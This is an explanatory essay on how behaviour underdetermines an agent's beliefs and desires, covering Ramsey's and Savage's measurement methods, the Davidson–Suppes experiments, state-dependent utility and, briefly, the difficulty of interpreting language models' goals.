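# Belief–desire tradeoffs: why behaviour alone does not fix what an agent wants

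## One set of choices, two unknowns

People explain an action by citing what the agent believes and wants. A man writes a cheque because he wants to pay a bill and believes that writing the cheque will pay it. Donald Davidson's *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995) uses this case to show that describing an action usually means describing a movement explained by the agent's reasons, which are beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this the belief–desire model of action. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, assigns numbers to the beliefs and desires, and researchers trying to work out what an AI system wants have also adopted the model.

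In the model, belief and desire produce an act together, so it is hard to infer either one from the act alone. If an observer changes the beliefs she ascribes to someone, a matching change in the desires can leave the act making as much sense as it did before. This is called a belief–desire tradeoff.

An agent here is anything that acts on some view of its situation in order to get something, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a computer program. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to an agent, and an interpreter is anyone who tries to find the right interpretation. Different interpretations are rivals if they fit the same evidence equally well.

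### The umbrella

An agent looks out of the window, picks up an umbrella and leaves the house. Presumably she thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. How well the act supports that reading depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she wants to stay dry.

Beliefs come in degrees, since few people leave home certain of rain or certain of sunshine. A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent believes something. At 1 she is certain it is true, at 0 she is certain it is false, and at 0.5 she believes it as strongly as its denial. Utility is a number for how strongly she wants an outcome, not how much it would please or benefit her. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades. Both may give a high utility to an outcome that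 is bad for them. The zero point and unit size of the utility scale are conventions, as they are on the Fahrenheit scale.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option, or one way the world might be, above another. It is a state of mind that may never show in her behaviour. For example, she may prefer a dry weekend to a wet one but have no means of bringing it about. When she does have options, her choice can express a preference, but Elliott (2021) notes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that an actual choice shows at most which of the available options she ranked highest, not her whole ranking.

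An option's expected utility is the sum of the agent's utilities for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her degree of belief that the outcome would follow. In the standard model, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

On interpretation A, the agent believes to degree 0.4 that it will rain. Taking the umbrella, rather than leaving it, makes her 6 units of utility better off if it rains and 2 units worse off if it stays dry. Her expected gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and her expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she takes the umbrella.

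On interpretation B, she thinks rain fairly unlikely, at 0.2, but having the umbrella in the rain is worth 12 units to her, and carrying it on a dry day loses her 1.5. The weighted gain is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and the weighted loss is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so she takes the umbrella, by the same margin as on A. Even an observer who knew how strongly she favoured taking it could not tell whether A or B was correct. B halves her probability of rain, doubles what is at stake if it rains, and adjusts the dry-weather loss to match. The same method produces endless other interpretations that fit equally well.

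Write *p* for her degree of belief in rain, *G* for the gain if it rains and *L* for the loss if it does not. She takes the umbrella when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If the model is right about her, the interpreter can infer only this one inequality from her act. If the interpreter already knows that *G* is 6 and *L* is 2, it follows that *p* is above 0.25. If *G* is known to be 12 and *L* 1.5, it follows only that *p* is above one ninth. An interpreter who knows none of the three numbers cannot rule out any degree of belief in rain above 0, because the inequality holds for any such *p* if *G* is large enough.

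In an earlier essay, *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson called a preference "the resultant of two unknowns", belief and desire. If we knew either one, we could infer the other from an agent's choices. Much everyday interpretation works because we are already fairly sure of one of them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of animals. An observer can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its behaviour. They argue that with language models, observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

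Rival explanations can also differ in kind. An agent who wants to get soaked, and believes that umbrellas funnel water down the neck, would also take an umbrella whenever it looks like rain. This explanation is implausible, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than her choice to take the umbrella.

### What the interpreter may use

How many rival combinations of beliefs and desires fit an agent depends on the evidence allowed, and writers on the subject have set very different limits. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, was the first to give a method for measuring both beliefs and desires from preferences. According to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he admitted the choices an agent makes or would make between specified alternatives, but not her own reports of how strongly she believes things. Elliott allows far more. He imagines an interpreter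 of an ordinary man called Karl who may know any physical fact about Karl's body, surroundings, ancestry and possible futures, as long as it is not stated in mental terms.

The kinds of evidence are easier to judge one at a time, because each brings an assumption with it. The agent's actual choices, such as taking an umbrella this morning and on a hundred others, are the weakest evidence. The choices she would make if offered them can show more. Suppose she believes that a spinner lands on red 30 per cent of the time, and she can bet on either rain or red to win the same prize. On A she should bet on rain, and on B she should bet on red. This test separates A from B only if the prize is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, which is an assumption about her desires. A defender of B can say that she values the prize more in the rain, so that a bet on rain fits B as well. Ramsey's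 method blocks this reply by first looking for a proposition whose truth does not matter to the agent either way.

The agent may also talk, and Davidson held that we generally learn exactly what someone wants or believes only by interpreting her speech. But saying "it will probably rain" is evidence of a belief about rain only if the words mean what they seem to mean and the speaker wants to be truthful. Speech therefore adds a third unknown, meaning, to belief and desire.

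What the agent has seen and heard is also evidence about her beliefs, because it helps cause them. If she has just read a forecast that gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, A is the natural guess, provided that she treats forecasts as most people do. Her internal structure, such as the nerve cells of a person or the numbers that pass through a computer model as it runs, might also carry traces of a belief that never affects behaviour. But someone still has to establish which internal state is the belief about rain.

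### Finding out, there being a fact, and predicting

Someone who says that behaviour does not settle what an agent wants may mean that we cannot find out, or that there is no fact to find out. The evidence underdetermines an agent's beliefs and desires when it fits more than one interpretation, but one of those interpretations can still be true and the others false. For example, nobody can now discover whether it rained on a given hillside on a given day ten thousand years ago, yet either it did or it did not.

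Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of several interpretations of an agent's beliefs and desires is correct. The classic argument for a similar claim, by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is about language. He held that rival translations of a foreign speaker's words could fit everything the speaker is disposed to say, and concluded that no fact makes one translation right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that his conclusion was not about the limits of a translator's knowledge.

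Quine moved from the modest claim to the strong one because he took the facts about meaning to be facts about observable behaviour. If two translations agree on all of that behaviour, there is no further fact for one of them to get right. A person who thinks that the speaker's brain or past also helps to make a translation correct can accept that behaviour underdetermines meaning without accepting the strong claim. Likewise, in the umbrella case, even if A and B both fit a lifetime of the agent's acts, this shows indeterminacy only if nothing besides acts could make A true and B false. The American philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of interpretation Elliott defends, counted more than acts. On his sort of account, indeterminacy arises only when several interpretations tie for best once everything relevant is counted.

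Some indeterminacy is harmless. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office and says that he left his keycard at home. There may well be no fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface somewhere, and it hardly matters. Davidson, discussing the interpretation of speech, compared the remaining freedom in choosing an interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison fits some pairs of interpretations. Doubling both the 6 and the 2 in interpretation A, for example, changes only the unit. The comparison is harder to accept for A and B, because a person who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and a person who gives it 0.2 seem to have different opinions about the weather.

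If an interpreter only wants to predict what the agent will do next, it often doesn't matter which of the rival interpretations they use. Suppose the sky brightens before she leaves, and she takes this as evidence that halves the odds of rain (her belief in rain divided by her belief in dry weather). On A the odds fall from two to three to one to three, a degree of belief of 0.25. On B they fall from one to four to one to eight, a degree of belief of one ninth. These are the thresholds found above, so on both interpretations she is now exactly undecided, and any further brightening will make her leave the umbrella behind. Predictions from A and B will therefore be right or wrong on the same mornings.

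Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as if it held that belief yields good predictions of what it does. They accept that several attributions may predict equally well, with no fact about which is correct. Applied strictly to the umbrella example, this view implies that the agent holds A's belief about rain and B's to the same extent. That is acceptable for predicting whether she will take an umbrella, but much less so for predicting how she would act if the stakes changed in a way that made A and B predict different choices.

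### Content from role

An attractive idea about what gives a desire its content lies behind these disputes. A desire's content is the thing it is a desire for. Something has to determine whether a physical state of a brain has the content "staying dry" instead of "getting wet" or "owning a boat". According to this idea, the state's role determines its content. A state is a desire to stay dry if it plays the role of such a desire, which includes steering the agent towards umbrellas and doorways when she expects rain. A role constraint is any condition of this kind that a state must meet to count as a belief or desire with a given content. Such constraints can come from a state's typical causes, its typical effects and its links to other states.

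The purest version looks only at how belief and desire produce action. In *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Jason Stanley quotes a pair of definitions that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984. Someone desires P if she has a disposition to do things that would generally lead to P, supposing her beliefs were true. She believes P if she has a disposition to do things that would generally get her what she wants, supposing P and the rest of her beliefs were true. Stalnaker deliberately defined each in terms of the other, because he took belief and desire to be paired dispositions.

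Defining belief and desire together by their role in producing action leaves room for rival interpretations. Consider a woman who is disposed to take an umbrella in wet weather. On one interpretation, she wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas funnel water down the neck. If her beliefs were true, taking an umbrella would tend to get her soaked, so she counts as having that desire. If umbrellas did work that way, taking one would tend to satisfy the desire, so she counts as having that belief. The ordinary interpretation, that she wants to stay dry and believes umbrellas keep the rain off, passes the same tests. Both pairs play the same role in producing action, and if that role is all that gives a state its content, nothing makes her desire a desire to stay dry. This threatens the account of what a desire is, and the problem would remain even for an interpreter who had seen everything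 she ever did.

Besides a belief's role in action, Stalnaker appealed to its causal connections with the world, which he said give it its determinate content. In good conditions, an agent believes that it is raining only if it is raining, and because it is. This counts against the funnel belief, since umbrellas do not do that and nothing in her surroundings would normally make her think they do. It helps much less with A and B, because both ascribe a belief about rain caused by the same clouds, and the two beliefs differ only in strength. Choosing between them by causes would require a further rule about how strong a belief those clouds ought to produce.

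Smith and colleagues mention other philosophers' view that a proper belief requires an internal structure that reflects the proposition believed, such as a sentence in a language of thought. They doubt that such a structure is necessary but allow that it might be enough. In the umbrella example, some quantity in the agent's head would have to be 0.4 and not 0.2, and we would need a reason to read it as her degree of belief in rain, since it could just as easily measure how much she minds getting wet.

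## Measuring desires and beliefs from choices

People cannot find the numerical strength of a belief, such as 0.4 for rain, by introspection. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) proposed to measure a belief by how far the believer is prepared to act on it. He rejected the feeling of conviction as a measure because our firmest beliefs often come with almost no feeling. No one, he observed, feels strongly about what he takes for granted.

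Ramsey's first example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one of the roads is right. The traveller sets off along it and sees someone far off across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the detour he will make to check. Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 10 units more to him than arriving at the wrong one, and he would give up at most 3 units to make the detour. If *p* is his degree of belief that he is on the right road, the expected benefit of asking is (1 − *p*) × 10. Setting this equal to 3 gives *p* = 0.7.

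Another traveller who would walk exactly as far, but who minds the wrong destination only half as much, must have a *p* of 0.4. The detour therefore measures belief only if the observer already knows the traveller's utilities. Money bets, the traditional measure, have the same problem. Ramsey thought betting sound in principle, but he noted that an extra pound is worth less to someone who has many, that some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others hate it, and that offering the bet may change the person's opinion.

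His solution was to find one belief whose strength can be determined from the agent's choices, whatever her utilities are. He could then use that belief to measure her utilities, and use those utilities to measure all her other beliefs.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose an interpreter can offer the umbrella agent any outcome. Ramsey took outcomes to be whole courses of the world, so "a piano" here is short for a complete state of affairs in which, among other things, the day is dry and she owns a piano. A gamble offers one outcome if some proposition is true and another if it is false.

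The interpreter begins by looking for an ethically neutral proposition, which is one whose truth makes no difference to how much the agent values any outcome. (The word "ethically" has nothing to do with morals here.) Take the proposition that a coin tossed in the next room lands heads, and suppose she cares about the coin only for what may hang on it. The interpreter offers her a choice between two gambles. One gives a piano if heads and a pencil if tails, and the other gives a pencil if heads and a piano if tails. She would much rather have a piano than a pencil, yet she is indifferent between the gambles. If she thought heads likelier than tails she would take the first, and if she thought tails likelier she would take the second. Write *h* for her degree of belief in heads and *u* for utility. Her indifference means that

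*h* × *u*(piano) + (1 − *h*) × *u*(pencil) = *h* × *u*(pencil) + (1 − *h*) × *u*(piano),

which rearranges to (2*h* − 1) × (*u*(piano) − *u*(pencil)) = 0. The prizes differ in utility, so *h* must be 0.5. The interpreter has measured a belief while knowing nothing about her utilities except that she prefers pianos to pencils.

The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so the interpreter can set the pencil at 0 and the piano at 1. Since the agent gives heads and tails equal weight, a gamble on the coin is worth the average of its two prizes. The interpreter looks for something that the agent ranks level with "a piano if heads, a pencil if tails". If that is a bicycle, its utility is 0.5. If she ranks an armchair level with "a piano if heads, a bicycle if tails", the armchair's utility is 0.75. If she ranks a lamp level with "a bicycle if heads, a pencil if tails", the lamp's utility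 is 0.25. Further halving makes the scale as fine as needed. To extend it above 1, the interpreter looks for an outcome that puts the piano midway between it and the pencil, and sets that outcome at 2.

Ramsey generalised the idea into a test for equal differences in utility. Suppose she is indifferent between "*w* if heads, *z* if tails" and "*x* if heads, *y* if tails". MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* that the equal chances then cancel and leave *u*(*w*) + *u*(*z*) = *u*(*x*) + *u*(*y*), so *w* exceeds *x* by exactly as much as *y* exceeds *z*. The interpreter can use this to catch mistakes. The utilities assigned to the armchair and the lamp add up to 1, and so do those of the piano and the pencil, so she ought to be indifferent between a coin gamble on the first pair and one on the second. If she prefers one gamble, the numbers do not measure her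 utilities.

The interpreter can now use the scale to measure how strongly she believes it will rain. He offers her a gamble that gives her a piano if it rains and a pencil if it stays dry. Suppose for now that she values each prize as much on a wet day as on a dry one. If *p* is her degree of belief in rain, the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Her degree of belief therefore equals the scale value of any prize she ranks level with the gamble. If that prize is the armchair, her degree of belief in rain is 0.75.

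Her choice between the gamble and the lamp distinguishes interpretations A and B of the umbrella case. If A is right, the gamble is worth 0.4 to her and she will prefer it to the lamp, which is worth 0.25. If B is right, the gamble is worth only 0.2 and she will prefer the lamp.

The prizes need not sit at 0 and 1. If she gets *x* when it rains and *y* when it does not, and she ranks this gamble level with a sure outcome *s*, then

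*p* = (*u*(*s*) − *u*(*y*)) / (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)).

So on A she should be indifferent between "a piano if it rains, a bicycle if it stays dry" and something at 0.7, since (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is again 0.4. Ramsey had to assume that every choice of prizes gives the same degree of belief in rain. If different prizes give different results, she has no single degree of belief for the method to find.

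The interpreter can use the coin to test the B defender's claim that rain changes what the prize is worth. Suppose the agent prefers the gamble to the lamp, and ranks it level with something at 0.4. The defender may say that she believes in rain only to degree 0.2, but that a piano on a wet day is worth 2 to her, and 0.2 × 2 is 0.4. Ramsey dealt with this in a footnote, where he required that the outcome she gets if it rains be one in which it rains. A wet day with a piano is then a separate item on the scale, and the interpreter can find its value by offering her "a wet day and a piano if heads, a dry day and a pencil if tails". If the defender is right, this gamble is worth 1, and she will rank it level with a dry day and a piano. On A it is worth 0.5, and she will rank it level with a dry day and a bicycle. The defender could try to save B again by claiming that she cares how the coin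 lands, but the coin's neutrality rules this out.

### What comes out unique, and on what terms

Ramsey listed eight axioms about preferences and stated, without a proof, that numerical utilities can represent the preferences of any agent who satisfies them. He said that filling in the details would be like working out to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley reconstructs the theorem from the general theory of measurement. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Degrees of belief are ratios of utility differences, which don't depend on either choice, so they are unique. If the pencil moves from 0 to 32 and the piano from 1 to 212, an outcome at 0.4 moves to 104, but (104 − 32) / (212 − 32) is still 0.4. Once the zero and unit are fixed, an interpreter cannot change the agent's degrees of belief and compensate by changing the utilities.

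Ramsey also argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. He defined a degree of belief in one proposition given another by a bet that is off unless the second proposition is true. He then derived the usual rules, including the rule that the degrees of belief in a proposition and its denial add up to 1. Someone whose degrees of belief broke these rules would choose differently depending on how the options were described, and a bettor could arrange a set of bets on which she would lose whatever happened.

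This method assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The interpreter uses that assumption to turn her rankings into numbers, and can find evidence against it only when the numbers are inconsistent. Ramsey knew that psychologists of his day rejected the theory behind it, on which desires and opinions completely determine what a person does. He thought the theory was close to the truth for deliberate choices and, like Newtonian mechanics, useful even though it was known to be false. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) recommends a reading on which he needed the theory to hold only for an ordinary person's considered rankings of outcomes and simple gambles, made when sober and calm.

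The agent must also rank infinitely many outcomes, because between any two that she values differently there has to be another exactly halfway in value. No outcome may be infinitely better than another. Her indifference must be transitive, so if she is indifferent between a bicycle and a gamble, and between the gamble and a rug, she must be indifferent between the bicycle and the rug. Her beliefs and desires must stay the same while the interpreter makes the offers, and she must not care about gambling for its own sake.

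Finally, she has to understand the offers and treat them as possible. Ramsey imagined that the interpreter had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince her of it. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that if she thinks the interpreter controls the rain, her opinion about whether it will rain will change. Richard Bradley's answer, as Elliott reports it, is to ask her to choose as if the options were available, without changing her other opinions. The interpreter then depends on hypothetical choices, which may not reveal what she prefers. She also could not in practice rank two complete courses of the world, because no one can hold even one in mind.

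### Savage's acts, states and consequences

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage used a different method to measure both desires and beliefs. He divided the agent's situation into states of the world, which she does not control, and consequences, which are what she ends up with. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. In the umbrella case, the states are rain and no rain. The act of leaving the umbrella at home assigns "soaked" to rain and "dry, with free hands" to no rain.

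Savage measured belief first, whereas Ramsey had started with utility. His basic test was like the earlier one with A and B, where the agent chooses between betting on rain and betting on the spinner for the same prize. Such choices rank events by how likely she thinks they are. With enough comparisons and a fine enough division of states, this ranking yields numerical degrees of belief, which can then be used to find her utilities. If she obeys Savage's axioms, exactly one set of degrees of belief and one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit, represent her preferences in this way.

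Savage had to assume that the prize, like every other consequence, is worth the same to her in every state, an assumption philosophers call state neutrality. Elliott gives the example of a swim in the sea, whose value surely depends on whether the water is cold and whether anyone has recently reported sharks. The defender of B denies state neutrality, and the next section discusses the rival interpretations that this denial allows. Ramsey needed a similar assumption only about the coin. He could let her value everything else differently in wet weather, provided that the outcomes specified the weather.

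Savage also had to assume that there are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, so that he could compare consequences independently of states. But many consequences are incompatible with some states. A constant act for "soaked by the rain" would have to leave the agent soaked by the rain even on a dry day, and no one could perform such an act or sensibly say how much she would like to. Elliott regards this as a serious defect of Savage's theory. He thinks Ramsey's gambles avoid it if we read Ramsey as allowing only gambles whose outcomes can occur together with their conditions.

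### A test at Stanford

Philosophers and psychologists tried Ramsey's method on people. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, recalls that he and Donald Davidson relied heavily on it in the 1950s. They were reacting to an earlier attempt at Harvard, in which the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee offered people small money gambles with stated odds. None of the subjects always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that the subjects' degrees of belief matched these odds, and concluded that utility did not increase in proportion to money.

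Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that one might as plausibly assume that utility rises in step with money. The same choices would then show that the subjects' degrees of belief differed from the odds, so the laboratory data exhibit the belief–desire tradeoff. This was a realistic concern because psychologists had by then found that people distort even simple odds.

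Davidson and colleagues looked for a chance event that the subject treated as equally likely to happen or not, rather than assuming that a coin toss or anything else met this condition. An event qualified if, for any two sums of money, the subject was indifferent between a gamble on the event and the same gamble with the outcomes swapped. For example, he should not care whether he loses 7 cents on heads and wins 13 on tails, or wins 13 on heads and loses 7 on tails. Ramsey's method begins with the same step, but uses worlds instead of sums of money.

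They then set the utility scale by assigning −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents. To find a sum with utility −3, they looked for the loss that would make a gamble, in which the subject won 6 cents if the event happened and took the loss if it did not, exactly as good as losing 4 cents for certain, since the average of 1 and −3 is −1. They looked for sums at −5, 3 and 5 in the same way, so that each subject would have six sums equally spaced in utility.

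Davidson and colleagues also had to test whether the spacing of these sums was real. Their main hypothesis lists thirteen indifferences that should hold among the six sums. Four of these determine the four unknown sums, and the other nine are predictions that a subject's choices could refute. According to Davidson and colleagues, the Harvard experiment had lacked a clear check of this kind. They also had subjects choose mostly between two gambles, so that any liking or dislike for gambling would largely cancel out.

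Davidson and colleagues tested nineteen male students at Stanford University in the spring of 1954 and published the work as a book in 1957. They concluded that for some individuals, in suitable circumstances, utility can be measured on a scale where differences are meaningful. They treated each subject as a separate experiment and did not claim that the hypotheses held for most people. They described their results on belief as more tentative than those on utility. Even in theory, they did not require a subject's degrees of belief to obey all the laws of probability, partly because of evidence that real people's do not. The experiment is good evidence that an interpreter can carry out the procedure with a cooperative student and a few cents. But money suits the method unusually well, because everyone can be presumed to prefer more of it to less, and the experimenter can adjust a sum by a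 cent at a time until the subject is indifferent.

Measurement went worse with prizes other than money. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), Davidson and Suppes aimed to measure utilities for such prizes and use them to predict further choices. As Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, seven music students chose among gambles with classical records as prizes, and many of their choices were intransitive. For example, a student might choose Bach over Haydn, Haydn over Brahms, and Brahms over Bach. No assignment of utilities fits these choices, because each record would need a higher utility than itself. Moscati suggests that most of the students found the records too alike.

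Davidson went on to study this instability with the economist Jacob Marschak. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) observes that a person does not always make the same choice when faced with the same options, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed, and it tests a theory that treats choice as partly a matter of chance. If they are right, one choice is weak evidence of a preference, and no behaviour plainly shows exact indifference, which every step of Ramsey's method relies on. Mosteller and Nogee had dealt with this difficulty by counting a subject as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. Moscati notes that by the 1970s strong experimental evidence had also built up against the larger assumption that people maximise expected utility.

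### Doing without neutral propositions

Even for an agent who does maximise expected utility, there may be no ethically neutral proposition to start from. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost no one is neutral even about whether Dan Quayle, the former American vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head, because in some possible worlds they have bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compared only worlds that differ in that one proposition, so the payout of any bet would not change. But this reply depends on a theory that Ramsey took from Ludwig Wittgenstein and that few philosophers now accept, which holds that the world consists of elementary facts that can each change while all the others stay fixed.

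Bradley defines neutrality without that theory. A proposition is neutral if adding it, or its denial, to any other proposition leaves the value of that other proposition unchanged. Elliott shows that nothing of interest passes this test. Suppose the other proposition is that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins. Adding that the coin lands heads means I get the money, while adding that it lands tails means I get kicked, so heads is not neutral. Similar examples rule out any proposition that could be either true or false. One can exclude these examples by counting only very specific outcomes, but then someone must show that a proposition neutral among all of those exists. Elliott finds no good reason to expect one, and rationality does not require it. If Ramsey's procedure is supposed to define degrees of belief, an agent without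 a neutral proposition would seem to have no degrees of belief.

Elliott's remedy is to change the way in which the interpreter identifies a belief of one half. Ramsey used the same two prizes in both gambles and swapped them. It is enough, however, to use prizes that the agent values equally, and these can differ in whether the proposition is true. Take an agent who dislikes rain. Suppose that a wet day with a piano is only as good to her as a dry day with an armchair, at 0.75, and that a wet day with a lamp is only as good as a dry day with a pencil, at 0. Offer her two gambles on rain:

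- a wet day with a piano if it rains, a dry day with a pencil if it does not;
- a wet day with a lamp if it rains, a dry day with an armchair if it does not.

The first is worth *p* × 0.75 and the second (1 − *p*) × 0.75. If she is indifferent between them, *p* is 0.5. She cares a lot about the rain, but the value of each outcome already includes her dislike of it, so it cannot distort the result. The interpreter can then build the scale as before, again substituting outcomes of equal value wherever a gamble would otherwise combine rain with a dry day.

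Elliott proves from axioms about such gambles that the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If the measured degrees of belief are also the same whichever prizes are used, they are unique, given the convention that what must be true gets 1 and what cannot be true gets 0.

Instead of assuming that a neutral proposition exists, the theorem assumes that for any two outcomes there is a proposition believed to degree one half, and a pair of stand-ins equal in value to those outcomes, such that the proposition is true in one stand-in and false in the other. Elliott thinks this is usually plausible, because for any world with an unnoticed coin toss in the distant past, there is an equally good world in which the coin fell the other way. Some outcomes may have no others equal to them in value, in which case certain differences in utility go unmeasured.

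The theorem covers only gambles with two outcomes. An agent who satisfies every axiom may rank a gamble with three outcomes in any way, so an interpreter cannot use the measured numbers to predict what she will do when offered one. Her degrees of belief need not obey the laws of probability either. Without a further axiom, she could be more confident of a thunderstorm with rain than of rain. Elliott welcomes both results because ordinary people are not perfectly coherent, and a method for measuring them should not assume that they are.

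He counts other difficulties as unsolved problems. Outcomes are still whole worlds, too detailed to describe to anyone. The agent must recognise every logical equivalence between descriptions of an outcome. Every gamble must have a sure outcome that she ranks equally with it, which again requires infinitely many outcomes, and the longer an interpreter spends on the comparisons, the more likely she is to change her mind. A finite theory would help with this last problem. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, had already constructed one with experiments in mind, but they relied on ethically neutral propositions.

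## Checking whether a rival interpretation fits the same choices

Ramsey's method distinguished interpretations A and B of the umbrella case by offering the agent a gamble in which a coin decides the weather, but nobody can make that offer. An interpreter can only let her choose among acts that bring her one thing if it rains and another if it stays dry, and B fits every such choice that A fits. B comes from a general recipe that turns any interpretation of an expected-utility maximiser into others that fit equally well, as a few lines of algebra show.

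### Rescaling utilities state by state

Once an interpreter gives up Savage's assumption of state neutrality, the utility of a consequence can depend on the state. Write *u*ₛ(*x*) for the utility of getting *x* in state *s*. Economists call such a utility state-dependent. If *p*(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in state *s*, and the act *f* brings her *f*(*s*) in that state, the act's expected utility is

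*U*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)),

where Σ means adding up over all the states.

To build a rival, the interpreter picks any positive number *k*(*s*) for each state. He divides the state's probability by *k*(*s*) and multiplies every utility in that state by it. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so he also divides each of them by their total, *N*:

*p*′(*s*) = *p*(*s*) / (*k*(*s*) × *N*) and *u*′ₛ(*x*) = *k*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*x*).

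When he recalculates the expected utility of an act, *k*(*s*) cancels in every state and leaves *U*(*f*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same for all acts, their ranking does not change.

The interpreter can also start from the probabilities he wants and set *k*(*s*) to *p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*). For the umbrella agent, a *k* of 2 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather turns A into B. Tsakas (2025) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that any probabilities will work, as long as both they and the agent's own give every state a positive probability. So an observer who knew how she ranked every possible act still could not tell which probabilities were hers.

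The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Leonard Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) works out the case Aumann sketched. Mrs Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she asks a decision theorist to infer his professional opinion from his bets. Mr Smith thinks the chances are even, but he would be so downhearted without her that money would be worth only half as much to him. He is therefore indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if she lives and one that pays $2 if she dies. The decision theorist, who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way, concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. Mrs Smith may decide to have the operation because of this estimate.

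Mr Smith's bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist gets no warning. Baccelli also describes two reactions to her death that would show up in his bets. In one, he would become cautious about money, so that the utility of a sum would be its square root. Suppose he believes to degree 0.5 that she will die, and to degree 0.1 that she will survive and a one-in-five draw will succeed. For a prize of $100 he prefers to bet on her survival and the draw, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. An interpreter who varies the prize will see his preference reverse and know that something is wrong. In the other, he would turn ascetic and want less money. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which no ranking of events by likelihood allows.

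If her death would leave him so devastated that nothing mattered to him, however, he would pay nothing for a bet on it, and his bets would make him look certain that she will live. This case also satisfies Savage's axioms. Baccelli concludes that even perfectly orderly bets support only one firm inference about belief, which is that the agent gives some chance to any event in which he would care about the prize.

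When Savage's axioms hold, there is an interpretation that gives the agent the same utilities in every state, but *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) stresses that its existence does not show that it is the true one. There may also be more than one such interpretation, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed with an example about two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and the agent, who spends only dollars, thinks the two rates equally likely. One interpreter pays her in dollars, assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate, and finds that she believes in each rate to degree 0.5. Another pays her in yen and assumes that a yen is worth the same to her at either rate. He finds her indifferent between getting 100 yen if the rate is 100 and getting 200 yen if the rate is 200, since each would buy her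 a dollar, and concludes that she believes in the rate of 100 to degree two thirds. Both interpreters have followed Savage's method, and their interpretations fit exactly the same choices.

Savage replied to Aumann by describing the consequences more fully. Mr Smith receives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just $50. Baccelli objects that this adds infinitely many more impossible acts to Savage's theory. The redescription also leaves no way to say that money is worth less to Mr Smith if his wife dies, which is plainly true. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

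### Recovering the beliefs

Some economists no longer try to separate belief from utility. For each state and consequence, they estimate only the product *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*x*), which the recipe leaves unchanged up to a common factor. These products are enough to predict a great deal of behaviour. The approach is reasonable for an insurer who wants to know which policies people will buy, but it does not help Mrs Smith find out what the surgeon thinks.

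Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also used as evidence the preferences an agent would have if the states had certain stated probabilities. In a related theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, Mr Smith ranks lotteries such as an even chance of "$50 and she is alive" and "$20 and she is dead". Because the lottery fixes the probabilities, his opinion of the operation doesn't affect his ranking, which shows what money is worth to him in each state. The interpreter then divides these values out of his ordinary bets to find his beliefs.

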